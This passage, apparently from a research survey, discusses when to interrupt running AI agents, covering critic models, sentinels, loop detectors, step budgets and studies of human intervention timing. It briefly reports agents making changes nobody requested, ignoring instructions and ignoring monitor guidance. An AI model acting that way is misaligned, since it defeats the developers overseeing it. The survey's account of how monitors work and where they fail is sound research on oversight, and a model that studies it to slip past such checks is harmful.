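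The user can also branch off from an earlier point. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a tool called VibeTrace that shows the run as a series of steps and lets the user start a new branch from any of them. One participant had discussed the features of a meal-suggestion app with the agent, which then built it in a style he didn't like. He branched off just before the agent started building and told it to settle the style with him first. This kept the discussion of features but dropped the design, and he liked the new version better. This is a single case, with no comparison to simply asking for a new style.

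Whether to keep the old conversation after an interruption may depend on why the developer stepped in. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the task stayed the same and the old conversation did no measurable harm. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the situation changed and removing the old conversation helped. If the agent has only chosen a poor approach, the developer could therefore keep the conversation and give better advice. If the instructions have changed substantially, the agent might do better with a new conversation and the existing files. No study has compared the two cases directly.

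A rollback in Cursor restores the files but not the conversation, so the two may no longer match. The developer can limit the confusion by telling the agent which files they restored and asking it to reread them.

A half-finished migration makes all three options risky. If the agent continues, it may convert some dates twice. Rolling back the files doesn't undo the changes to the database, and an agent that starts afresh may have no record of the migration. Before choosing, the developer needs to find out which tables have changed, or restore the database from a backup made before the migration. Restoring the backup also undoes every other change made since then, so the developer has to re-enter any orders customers placed in that time.

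## When does correcting a running agent help, and when does it harm?

A developer who thinks a run is going wrong can rarely be sure that it would fail without a correction. Correcting the agent might rescue the run or spoil one that would have succeeded. Whether corrections help on balance depends on how often the agent fails without them and how it responds to them.

### The break-even failure rate

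Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, turn this trade-off into a formula. Suppose an agent does the same tasks twice, once alone and once with interventions. Let p be the share of tasks it fails alone. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that succeed with interventions, and the disruption rate d is the share of its successes that fail with them. Interventions then rescue p × r of all tasks and spoil (1 − p) × d, so

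change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive if p·r is greater than d − p·d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, and therefore

p > d/(r + d)

Interventions help only if the agent's failure rate is above a threshold. If an intervention is as likely to spoil a run that would have succeeded as to rescue one that would have failed, the threshold is 50%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a small pilot before switching on any automatic intervention. They ran one with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, using an agent built on the model Qwen-3-8B. Interventions rescued 12% of the agent's failures and spoiled 56% of its successes, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of the time on its own. It failed 89% of the time, and the interventions raised its success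 rate by 4.7 percentage points because it had few successes to spoil.

The condition isn't much of a prediction within the pilot, because it holds exactly when interventions rescue more runs than they spoil. The formula becomes useful for new tasks with a different failure rate, but using it there assumes that r and d stay the same, and they can change a lot. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several sources, interventions rescued 7 of the same model's 42 failures and spoiled 11 of its 58 successes. Those rates put the threshold at 53% instead of 82%.

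Fifty tasks is also a very small sample when the agent hardly ever succeeds. The pilot's rates are consistent with 150 runs (three per task), of which 16 were rescued and 9 spoiled. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

The formula also weights every run equally, which a developer may not want. If preventing one failure is worth as much as ten ordinary successes, r should be multiplied by ten, which lowers the pilot's threshold from 82% to 32%. An agent about to damage customer records is therefore worth interrupting at a much lower risk of failure than one fixing a typo.

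### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In the main experiment, Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of giving a random example from a failed run a higher failure score than a random example from a successful run. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect critic would score 1. The 1,372 test examples came from only 21 tasks.

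When the critic's estimated probability of failure was high enough, the harness either rolled back the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that it "may lead to task failure," with a request to reconsider. The researchers tested both methods with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities corrected for overconfidence, four variants in all. They allowed up to three interventions per run.

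The table shows changes in percentage points, calculated from the reported success rates. GAIA is a set of general assistant tasks that involve web searches and other tools.

| Tasks | Model | Success alone | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
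| GAIA (30) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld (202) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The losses are much better established than the gains. GAIA has so few tasks that differences under about 12 points could be due to chance, but MiniMax's losses are far larger than that. The best gain, 2.8 points, has a one-sided p-value of 0.014. Multiplying by four to correct for testing four variants gives 0.056, just over the usual 0.05 threshold.

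With the critic, 46.1% of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs ended with no answer, compared with 3.3% without it. A run with Qwen shows how this can happen. The agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, and it immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic objected, so the agent started searching. The search led to more objections, and the agent ran out of steps before giving its answer.

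### Could a better critic have fixed this?

Vasudev and colleagues changed several parts of the setup for Qwen on HotPotQA, but success stayed below the 57% that the agent reached alone. Success ranged from 43% to 54% as they varied how certain the critic had to be before intervening. Intervening at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic. A difference of two questions in 100 is well within chance, so the critic's accuracy made very little difference here. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the original one with 0.6 billion.

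Changing the message had mixed effects. Leaving out the warning text helped Qwen slightly and hurt GLM. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the standard warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The explanation was longer than the warning but contained no facts that the agent lacked, because the same model wrote it after looking at the same run.

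They also estimated what a perfect critic could achieve by counting interventions only in runs that would otherwise fail. Disruption is then zero, so the gain is p × r. On HotPotQA, this ceiling was 4.0 points for MiniMax, 4.7 for GLM and 7.7 for Qwen. They summarize it inconsistently, as 4 to 8 points in the introduction, 3 to 8 in the discussion of the test and 1 to 3 in the conclusion. The 1 to 3 points look more like the gains measured on ALFWorld.

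This ceiling is for rolling back an action, and it is low because rollback rescued only 11% to 18% of the failing runs. A message that rescued half of them would have a much higher ceiling, even with the same critic.

### Early interventions

Vasudev and colleagues report that in every run the critic spoiled, the agent alone would have had the right answer at its first or second step. They therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps, and estimate that waiting recovers two or three points.

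Their other results suggest this advice may only suit quick questions. When they allowed rollbacks only after step 5, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA reached 53%, still below its rate without intervention. On ALFWorld, where early interventions had helped, the same rule lowered success from 5.8% to 4.3% with rollbacks and left it unchanged with warnings.

A coding agent can't have fixed a bug by its second step, and in Patel and colleagues' runs, the agent typically made its first edit after the halfway point. Interrupting an agent while it is still reading files therefore can't spoil a finished solution, but it can still send the agent in the wrong direction.

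### Warnings and corrections

The invoice message differs from the critic's warning because it tells the agent something that it couldn't have known. The results of Zou and colleagues, who sent web agents a missing detail partway through a task, show how much this can matter. With Claude Opus 4.5, the message rescued 70 runs and spoiled 1, while 73 failed and 21 succeeded either way. So

- p = (70 + 73)/165 = 0.87
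- r = 70/143 = 0.49
- d = 1/22 = 0.05
- threshold = d/(r + d) = 9%

The other five models had thresholds between 32% and 67%. Without the message, each model failed far more often than its threshold, so the message helped all five.

The recovery rate mostly measures how useful the missing detail was, because the agent could rarely succeed without it. It doesn't show that corrections rescue half of all failing runs, and it provides little evidence about rescuing an agent that had all the facts and made a mistake. The disruption rate is based on a single spoiled run out of 22, and one more would have raised the threshold to 16%.

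The comparison is somewhat fairer on their 165 tasks with an unnecessary constraint that the user later withdrew, because Opus solved 50 of them without the message withdrawing it. The message rescued 41 of the other 115 and spoiled 6 of the 50, for a threshold of 25%. (These figures follow the main text's labels for rescued and spoiled runs, which the appendix caption swaps.) Mistral Large 3, a weaker agent, lost 10 of the 21 tasks it would otherwise have solved, even though the message was true and relevant.

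Patel and colleagues' coding experiment more cleanly separates the effect of the information from the effect of the interruption. When they resumed failed runs, 35% recovered with a repair plan and 4% without one. They never gave a plan to a run that was going to succeed, so the disruption rate is unknown.

In the UTC job, the developer knows that the run will fail unless someone tells the agent about the invoices. Then p is 1, so a message can't ruin a run that would have succeeded, and any chance of recovery is a gain. If the developer only feels that the migration looks odd, p is much lower and a message is of little use. Asking "Are you sure about this?" is close to the critic's warning. The developer could read the migration script first, then send either a specific objection or nothing.

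### Mid-run feedback to coding agents

Vasudev and colleagues tested models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports, but each model wrote its fix in one go, without tools, so they did not test agents on software tasks. Several other studies from 2026 gave coding agents feedback mid-run, and most found that it helped.

In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the sentinel, to read each action before the harness runs it. The sentinel can let the action through, pause for human input, or block it and send the agent an explanation of the problem. In one case, the agent was supposed to stop a documentation tool from giving unnecessary warnings. It proposed a new branch that did nothing, so the program would still have reached the old warning code. The sentinel blocked the edit, and the agent moved the check to where it would take effect.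 The fix passed the tests, but the agent failed the same task when it ran without the sentinel.

On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder solved 15 alone and 22 with the sentinel, including eight it had failed alone, but it failed one it had solved alone. With SWE-PRM, another critic that used a model of the same size and gave feedback every five steps, the agent gained one task and lost six. Both critics intervened roughly five times per task, but Zhao and colleagues judged 45% of the sentinel's interventions beneficial and only 1% of SWE-PRM's.

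The table compares these results with the earlier ones. Only the two rows for Zhao and colleagues share the same tasks and agent.

| Study and agent | Intervention | p | r | d | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | Rollback | 42% | 0.17 | 0.19 | 53% |
| Vasudev and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld pilot | Rollback | 89% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 82% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder | Feedback every five steps | 70% | 0.03 | 0.40 | 93% |
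| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder | Specific feedback before an action | 70% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 23% |
| Zou and colleagues, Opus 4.5 | User withdraws a constraint | 70% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Zou and colleagues, Opus 4.5 | User adds a missing detail | 87% | 0.49 | 0.05 | 9% |

Specific content is probably only part of why the sentinel succeeded. It also acts before the damage is done, and Zhao and colleagues trained it on 5,680 labeled decisions. Chance matters too, with only 50 tasks. A change meant only to save computation altered very few of the sentinel's decisions, but it cut the number of solved tasks from 22 to 18.

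Zhao and colleagues also report that false alarms did less harm than missed errors. With versions of the sentinel that raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, the agent solved only 17 or 18 tasks. In the question-answering experiment, however, false alarms did the damage. The results probably differ because an agent can check a specific objection against the code and dismiss it if it's wrong, but can't check a general prediction of failure.

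Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, ran a much larger test, with six agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every five or ten steps, a small critic model pointed out errors and gave high-level advice. Trained critics raised success rates by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. An untrained critic helped most of the agents much less, and it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 20.4% to 16.8%. After training, the same critic model raised that agent's rate from 20.4% to 34.8%. Without a critic, the agent failed about 80% of the tasks, so the untrained critic's threshold must have been above 80% and the trained critic's below it.

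Working alone, all six agents failed at least 78% of the tasks, and the formula predicts that interventions help most easily at high failure rates. Some of the gain came from finishing on time. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs alone and in about 80% with a trained critic, which received the number of steps left and could recommend submitting. Zhao and colleagues also tried one of these trained critics on Qwen3-Coder, which fails less often. The agent solved 14 of 50 tasks with the critic and 15 without it.

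Detailed advice can help more than high-level advice if the adviser is strong. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the adviser, the score of an agent built on Qwen3-32B rose from 8.8% to 26.8% with high-level advice and to 40.6% with detailed advice. But the agent often copied Opus's code. In 23 of the 50 tasks examined, copied code made up more than 30% of the lines in the agent's final fix. When Opus suggested several possible fixes without choosing one, the agent tended to pick the wrong one. Developers who know the right fix can give it to the agent, but if they are unsure, they shouldn't expect it to choose well from a list.

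Evidence from everyday work is positive but modest. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents and adds guidance, invisible to the user, when it detects a loop, a failing tool call or a departure from the instructions. In a 15-day randomized trial, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session with the system on, and the agents used 5.3% fewer tokens. The paper doesn't report whether the agents completed more tasks in the trial.

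Nanda and colleagues also report that agents recovered in 91% of the cases with a single intervention. They counted an agent as recovered if the misbehavior didn't return in the next 15 steps and the agent made progress, but some of these agents would have stopped misbehaving anyway. The effect was smaller in a separate comparison with a control group, where the system found misbehavior in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and in 15.1% when it also gave guidance.

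Agents often correct their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using desktop programs and websites. The agents recovered unaided from 55% of the errors on desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and from 33% on web tasks, typically within three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its desktop errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%. An error is therefore weaker evidence of a failing run than it looks, and waiting a few steps does little harm if nothing irreversible is about to happen. But the study didn't test any interventions, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors a message would have fixed.

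Few of these results come from strong coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest one tested, solved 33 of 50 tasks with Zhao and colleagues' sentinel and 30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feedback needs a lower threshold to help an agent that fails less often. If an agent fails only 10% of its tasks, feedback with the sentinel's 23% threshold would do more harm than good, unless the developer or monitor saves it for runs much more likely than average to fail.

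### Choosing among finished runs

Instead of correcting a run, the developer can let it finish, have the agent try again from the start, and keep the better result. This can't disrupt the first run. On HotPotQA, picking the better of two runs would have gained 6.7 points for GLM and 11.0 each for Qwen and MiniMax, according to Vasudev and colleagues' results table, though their text says 11 to 17. For every model, this gain is larger than the gain from rolling back actions with a perfect critic.

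Someone still has to recognize the better result. When two runs differed, the critic that predicted failure so well chose correctly on 7 of 11 questions with GLM and only 2 of 8 with Qwen. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to trust the critic to choose between runs.

Choosing works better in some coding experiments, where a model called a verifier scores the finished fixes. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) sets out the usual comparison, in which a verifier should beat a random choice and can at best match a choice based on the hidden tests. The gains vary widely:

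| Work | Finished runs per task | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-World* (2026) | 8 | 13.2 points with its own verifier, 4 to 5 with two others |
| *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) | 32 | 4.5 points for the largest model, up to 7.9 for smaller ones |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) | 3 | 1.1 to 2.4 points on three sets of software tasks |

A verifier can also do worse than chance. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), a verifier trained only on whether runs succeeded chose well among runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worse than random among runs by Opus 4.5. Verifiers that also learned from more detailed criteria helped with both models.

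Eight runs cost about eight times as much as one, and a developer without a good verifier has to compare the results by hand. The same work describes a cheaper method, which makes one attempt at a time and stops once the verifier's score is high enough. With the detailed criteria, this took 1.35 attempts on average. Each attempt also needs its own copy of the project and its data, since two agents can't both migrate the shop's live database.

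Repeated runs help when the agent has all the information it needs and only sometimes gets the task right, but they can't supply a missing requirement. If nobody tells the agent about the invoices, all eight runs will probably convert them to UTC, and a verifier given only the original request may well score the most thorough conversion highest.

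## Can software tell when to step in?

Software can detect when an agent keeps repeating itself, and late in a run it can often predict failure better than chance. It is still unclear whether software can pick the moment when a message would help most, partly because few researchers have measured that directly. Oasis detected breakpoints in a person's work, whereas these detectors monitor the agent.

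### What should a detector predict?

A detector might predict that the run will fail, that a person watching would step in now, or that stepping in now would improve the result. In the UTC job, one of these can be true when the others are not. Suppose a date test fails three times. A developer watching would probably step in, but the agent finds the cause by itself on the fourth attempt. Later all the tests pass and the agent writes a tidy migration. The run will now fail because the migration will change the invoices, but anyone who doesn't know about the invoices has no reason to step in. An automatic warning wouldn't improve the result, because the agent can't learn the invoice rule from it.

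Researchers usually train detectors on the outcomes of runs or on records of what people did, because those labels are easy to collect. *AgentForesight* (2026), which monitors groups of cooperating agents, comes closer to measuring whether stepping in would help. It looks for the "decisive error", the step whose correction would have turned failure into success. But a monitor that finds this step still needs a way to determine the correction.

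### Predicting failure

A detector can have a high accuracy score even if it uses little information about the run it is judging. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easy task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the hard one 90%. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing, so it can't help a developer choose which attempt to interrupt.

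The researchers then compared runs of the same task by the same model. Early in a run, existing monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. In a large set of Llama 3 runs, the score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Failures by stronger models were harder to predict. Among 17 models, the score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. This may help explain why Vasudev and colleagues' accurate critic helped so little, since its score of 0.94 also came from pooling different tasks.

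Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. In their main test, stopping runs early was worthwhile only when the score within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Sending a message might be worthwhile at lower accuracy, because sending one by mistake doesn't discard the run.

Software can't reliably tell when to step in by asking the agent how confident it is. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested this on difficult web searches. Halfway through a run, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.68 for another model reading the run. The agent's confidence became the better guide only at the end, when it was too late to save much work.

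### Predicting when a person would step in

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded when people actually intervene. Twenty people each did 20 tasks on websites with an agent in their browser. Ten were set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten were their own choice. They could pause the agent or take over at any time. The resulting dataset of 400 runs, CowCorpus, shows four styles of involvement:

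| Style | When the person stepped in | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom, usually late | They tended to keep control |
| Hands-on | Often, usually fairly late | They took turns with the agent |
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent did most tasks from start to finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | They gave control back |

The researchers decided on four groups before sorting the 20 users, and the groups were small, so the number of groups is not a firm finding.

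They then trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. Their input was the earlier actions, the current page and the agent's proposed action. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Gemma 27B, from 23.9% to 85.3%. But users had intervened at only 37 of the 251 test steps, so always predicting "no intervention" would have been just as accurate. The untrained model had predicted an intervention at almost nine steps in ten, so training mostly made it predict fewer. The reported rates imply that the trained model predicted 16 interventions, 8 of them correctly, and missed 29 of the 37 that occurred.

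Because accuracy rewards silence, Guo and colleagues also scored the timing of the predictions. For each real intervention,

timing score = σ(hit − 0.2 × sum of d²) / σ(1), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here "hit" is 1 if the model predicted the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of steps by which each false alarm came too early. A hit with no false alarms scores 1. A hit with one false alarm scores 0.75 if the alarm came two steps early and 0.02 if it came five steps early. By this formula, a model that never raised an alarm would score 0.68, but the results table gives it 0, so the researchers apparently scored that case separately.

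The trained Gemma scored 0.303, up from 0.187 without training. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293 with no special training, a difference too small to mean much with 37 interventions. The score also counts early warnings as mistakes, although a warning five steps before a person would have noticed the problem could be the most useful kind.

Finally, they built a smaller trained model into the agent, so that it asked the user to step in only when the model predicted an intervention. Users rated this version 36.8% higher on average across six questions about its usefulness. The comparison is weak because only four of the original 20 participants came back, and the other 12 raters had never used the old version. The old version also asked users to approve each action, so people may have liked the new one because it asked less often, rather than because of when it asked. Testing a version that asked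 equally rarely but at random moments would have separated the two effects.

People stepped in on web tasks because the agent made mistakes, went in circles or hadn't been told a preference, and developers give similar reasons for interrupting coding agents. But the web runs averaged seven to nine steps and lasted two minutes or less, while a coding run can involve hundreds of tool calls. Mistakes can also be harder to see in code. A user can tell at a glance that the agent has picked the wrong airport, but a wrong edit to a date function may look fine. The web agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current agents probably go wrong in different places. A detector for coding would therefore need records of developers at work.

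### Do people agree on the moment?

Training on human interventions makes most sense if different people would step in at roughly the same points. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested whether they would with a coding agent. The study is very small, with a single author and one labeled run, in which Claude took 56 actions to fix a bug in the astronomy library astropy. Three annotators with the same instructions separately marked where someone should have told the agent to pause, reflect or clarify.

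They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. All three never flagged the same action, and only six actions got two flags. Modgil measured the agreement with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

α is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On average, two annotators disagreed about whether to flag an action 27.38% of the time. If the 29 flags had fallen at random, the annotators would have disagreed 28.74% of the time, so α = 1 − 27.38/28.74 = 0.047. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The agent fixed the bug without any of these interventions, so a flag did not mean that this run would fail.

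Modgil also tried four kinds of automatic trigger:

- Accumulated state: a program tracks the "frustration" that a human developer would feel in the agent's place, and the trigger fires when it passes 0.7.
- Patterns: the trigger fires, for example, when the agent makes the same call three times in five actions with at least two errors.
- Wording: the trigger looks for phrases in the agent's reasoning that suggest it is going in circles, or for a sharp drop in tone.
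- Model judge: a language model reads the agent's reasoning and applies the annotators' instructions to each action.

None of them matched the annotators well. The state triggers fired on 39% to 83% of the actions in five runs, because frustration passed the threshold in the first part of each run and stayed above it. Among the judges, GPT-5.4 mini never fired. The best F1 score from GPT-5.4 or Claude was 0.22. F1 combines the share of a judge's alarms that were right with the share of the annotators' flagged actions that the judge found. An earlier test of the same Claude setup gave 0.55, so this figure is unstable.

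Modgil first explained the constant frustration by saying that agents build it up faster than it fades and never recover. A later erratum withdraws that explanation because the fading never ran in these tests and the program had no rule that could lower frustration, so the level could only rise. The firing rates are still correct, but they describe the program, not the agents. The agreement result stands because the annotators didn't use the program. Any running total that can't fall, such as the number of errors since the start, has the same flaw. Counting errors over only the last few actions avoids this.

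### Signs of a stuck run

A repeated tool call is the easiest sign to check. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as the same call with the same arguments and the same result, so rerunning a test and getting a new error doesn't count. But an agent that keeps checking on a slow build may fit this definition, because it can get "running" each time. This is one reason *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) exempts test reruns and commands whose results change over time.

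In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight that fail. Any different call resets the count, so an agent that alternates between two useless calls never triggers either response. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares each call with the last 20, which should catch such cycles.

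An agent can also vary its commands and keep hitting the same error. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, looked for this in 60 coding runs by comparing the first line of each error message, with numbers and file paths removed. Nine of the ten failed runs repeated an error, but so did 36 of the 50 successful ones. If software had raised an alarm at the first repeated error, 9 of the 45 alarms (20%) would have been in runs that failed, close to the 17% failure rate across all runs. Repetition is normal in debugging, so software needs some way to tell whether the agent is learning from each attempt.

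Li and colleagues built a guard that starts with cheap checks and intervenes gradually:

1. After each tool call, fixed rules look for repeated errors, a high number of errors or an unusually long run.
2. If a rule fires, a language model reads a summary of the recent actions and judges whether the agent is stuck or still making progress.
3. If the judge is confident that the agent is stuck, the harness sends a message that describes the repetition and suggests a different approach.
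4. If the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck, the harness ends the run.

On 277 tasks, the guard by itself cut costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8. The success rate rose by 1.5 points for Sonnet and fell by 1.4 for Opus, about four tasks in each case. The guard saves some money, but there is little sign that it rescues many failing runs. In one case, the agent had edited the same file 11 times without running a test. After the message, it read the tests, ran them and finished in 31 turns, while an agent without the guard took 42.

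Loops are fairly rare in everyday use. Nanda and colleagues found them in about 5% of roughly 43,000 runs at Meta. Their monitor works in parallel with the agent, so its guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had already recovered.

A monitor can also track stages of work. The one in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) warns an agent that spends too long searching for the source of a bug, and blocks it from submitting a fix it hasn't checked. According to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the researchers evaluated the monitor on 86 runs chosen because the problems were reproducible. That choice makes it hard to tell how often the monitor would disturb a run that was going well.

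### Edits outside the task

In 6.6% of runs at Meta, agents made changes that nobody had requested, and in 16% they failed to follow instructions. Detecting these errors takes a model that can compare the agent's actions with the request. Nanda and colleagues required their detectors to be right in at least 80% of alarms, which still allows up to one alarm in five to be false. Even when an alarm was correct, the guidance it triggered sometimes led the agent to end its turn and interrupt the developer to ask how to proceed. In a sample of runs that hadn't recovered, the most common reason was that the agent had ignored the guidance.

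A simpler check is a list of files the agent may edit. If the task is to fix a typo in the page footer, an edit to the payment code should trigger an alarm. The list is much less useful for the UTC job, which involves files all over the project. Changing the invoices is also within the scope of the original request, which was to move all dates to UTC.

### Time and cost limits

A single limit for all projects works poorly. In Li and colleagues' runs on the plotting library Matplotlib, failures averaged 45 turns and successes 20. On the documentation tool Sphinx, the averages were 36 and 31, so a limit that caught most failures would have cut off many successes. Their guard therefore sets a budget for each project:

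budget = 1.25 × the 90th percentile of turns in earlier successful runs

If nine in ten successful runs took 40 turns or fewer, the budget is 50 turns. Exceeding the budget triggers a review by the judge but doesn't itself end the run.

A step limit can do surprisingly well against a trained monitor. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* compares the two at several rates of false alarms, meaning the share of successful runs that the detector wrongly stops. These results are for an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B:

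| Target rate of false alarms | Failing runs caught: monitor | Failing runs caught: step count | Tokens saved: monitor | Tokens saved: step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 19.8% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 29.9% | 28.0% | 22.1% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 50.9% | 49.0% | 33.7% |

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the work resumes after the run is stopped. At the 25% setting, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs. The reported percentages imply that 114 of them would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch turned 23 of the 114 failures into successes but 22 of the 80 successes into failures, for a net gain of one run. When the new attempt could consult the old edits, those numbers were 33 and 7. This raised the overall success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% but used 44% more tokens than letting every run finish.

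A limit should also take effect between actions where possible, since stopping the agent during the migration could leave it half done.

### One right moment or several?

The annotators' disagreement could mean there was no right moment to step in, or there were several acceptable ones. In Modgil's run, the agent struggled with the same problem from about action 29 to 50, and a message anywhere in that stretch might have worked equally well. If one annotator flags action 35 and another flags 37, they agree for practical purposes, but α counts two disagreements. Modgil released the labels, so someone could check how much agreement improves when nearby flags count as a match.

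The annotators may also have been answering different questions. One of them used "clarify" for 13 of 15 flags. Modgil had to discard one annotator's first attempt, which flagged 53 of the 56 actions, and explain the task again.

Measuring outcomes would avoid choosing between annotators. Researchers could save a run at several points, continue from each one many times with and without a message, and compare how often the agent succeeds. A peak at one point would indicate a single right moment, similar gains over a long stretch would indicate several, and no gain anywhere would mean the message didn't help. Patel and colleagues did part of this with their repair plans and found no significant difference between the four points, which fits a long stretch of suitable moments better than a single one.

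This method requires a lot of computation. Estimating a success rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 continuations, so testing all 56 actions with and without a message would take 11,200. Testing only five points this way would take 1,000, and researchers could reduce the number of continuations needed per run by combining results from many runs.

The result would also depend on the message. "Invoices stay in local time" is most useful before the migration starts, while a hint about a failing test may help more once the agent has seen the test fail. Tests also can't measure everything a developer cares about. A developer may want to step in because they dislike the design of working code, and a record of their past interventions would then be a better guide than the success rate.

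## When should the agent stop and ask?

In the UTC job, the agent would have found while reading the project that the invoice code calls the shared date functions. Asking whether invoices should move to UTC too could have prevented the whole problem. But a developer who had to settle every such detail might as well write the code by hand. The agent therefore needs a way to decide which doubts to ask about, and when.

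### Acting, asking or leaving it alone

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analyzes this decision for a much simpler assistant. LookOut, a Microsoft research project, read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with the appointment filled in. This is mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the person or the system may take the next step, ask a question or hand over control.

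Seven of Horvitz's twelve principles bear directly on asking:

| Principle | What it could mean in the UTC job |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals | "All dates" may not include invoices |
| Consider the user's attention in timing a service | Hold the question while the developer is concentrating |
| Weigh costs, benefits and uncertainty before acting | Compare the harm of wrongly changed invoices with the bother of a question |
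| Use dialog to resolve key uncertainties | Ask about invoices, not about variable names |
| Keep poor guesses cheap | Make the invoice change easy to undo |
| Match the precision of the service to the uncertainty | Convert what is clearly in scope and leave the rest |
| Let the user refine the result | List the tables still in local time |

The other five are that automation should be worth more than doing the job by hand, users should be able to start and stop it easily, and the system should behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning from the user.

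Horvitz chooses between the options by comparing their expected utilities. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the agent guesses that invoices should move to UTC, and let p be the probability that it is right. The values below are made up to illustrate the method.

| | Invoices should move | Invoices should stay |
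|---|---|---|
| Act: change the invoices | 100 | 0 |
| Ask first | 80 | 70 |
| Leave the invoices alone | 20 | 100 |

A question costs 20 points if the answer is yes, and 30 if it is no and the developer has to explain. The expected values are

- acting: 100p + 0(1 − p) = 100p
- asking: 80p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 10p
- leaving alone: 20p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 80p

Asking beats leaving the invoices alone when 70 + 10p > 100 − 80p, or p > 30/90 ≈ 0.33. Acting beats asking when 100p > 70 + 10p, or p > 70/90 ≈ 0.78. So the agent should leave the invoices alone when p is below 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78.

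If the agent couldn't ask, it would have a single threshold of 100/180, or 0.56. This is the harm of acting wrongly (100) divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of acting rightly (100 − 20 = 80). The break-even failure rate for corrections has the same form.

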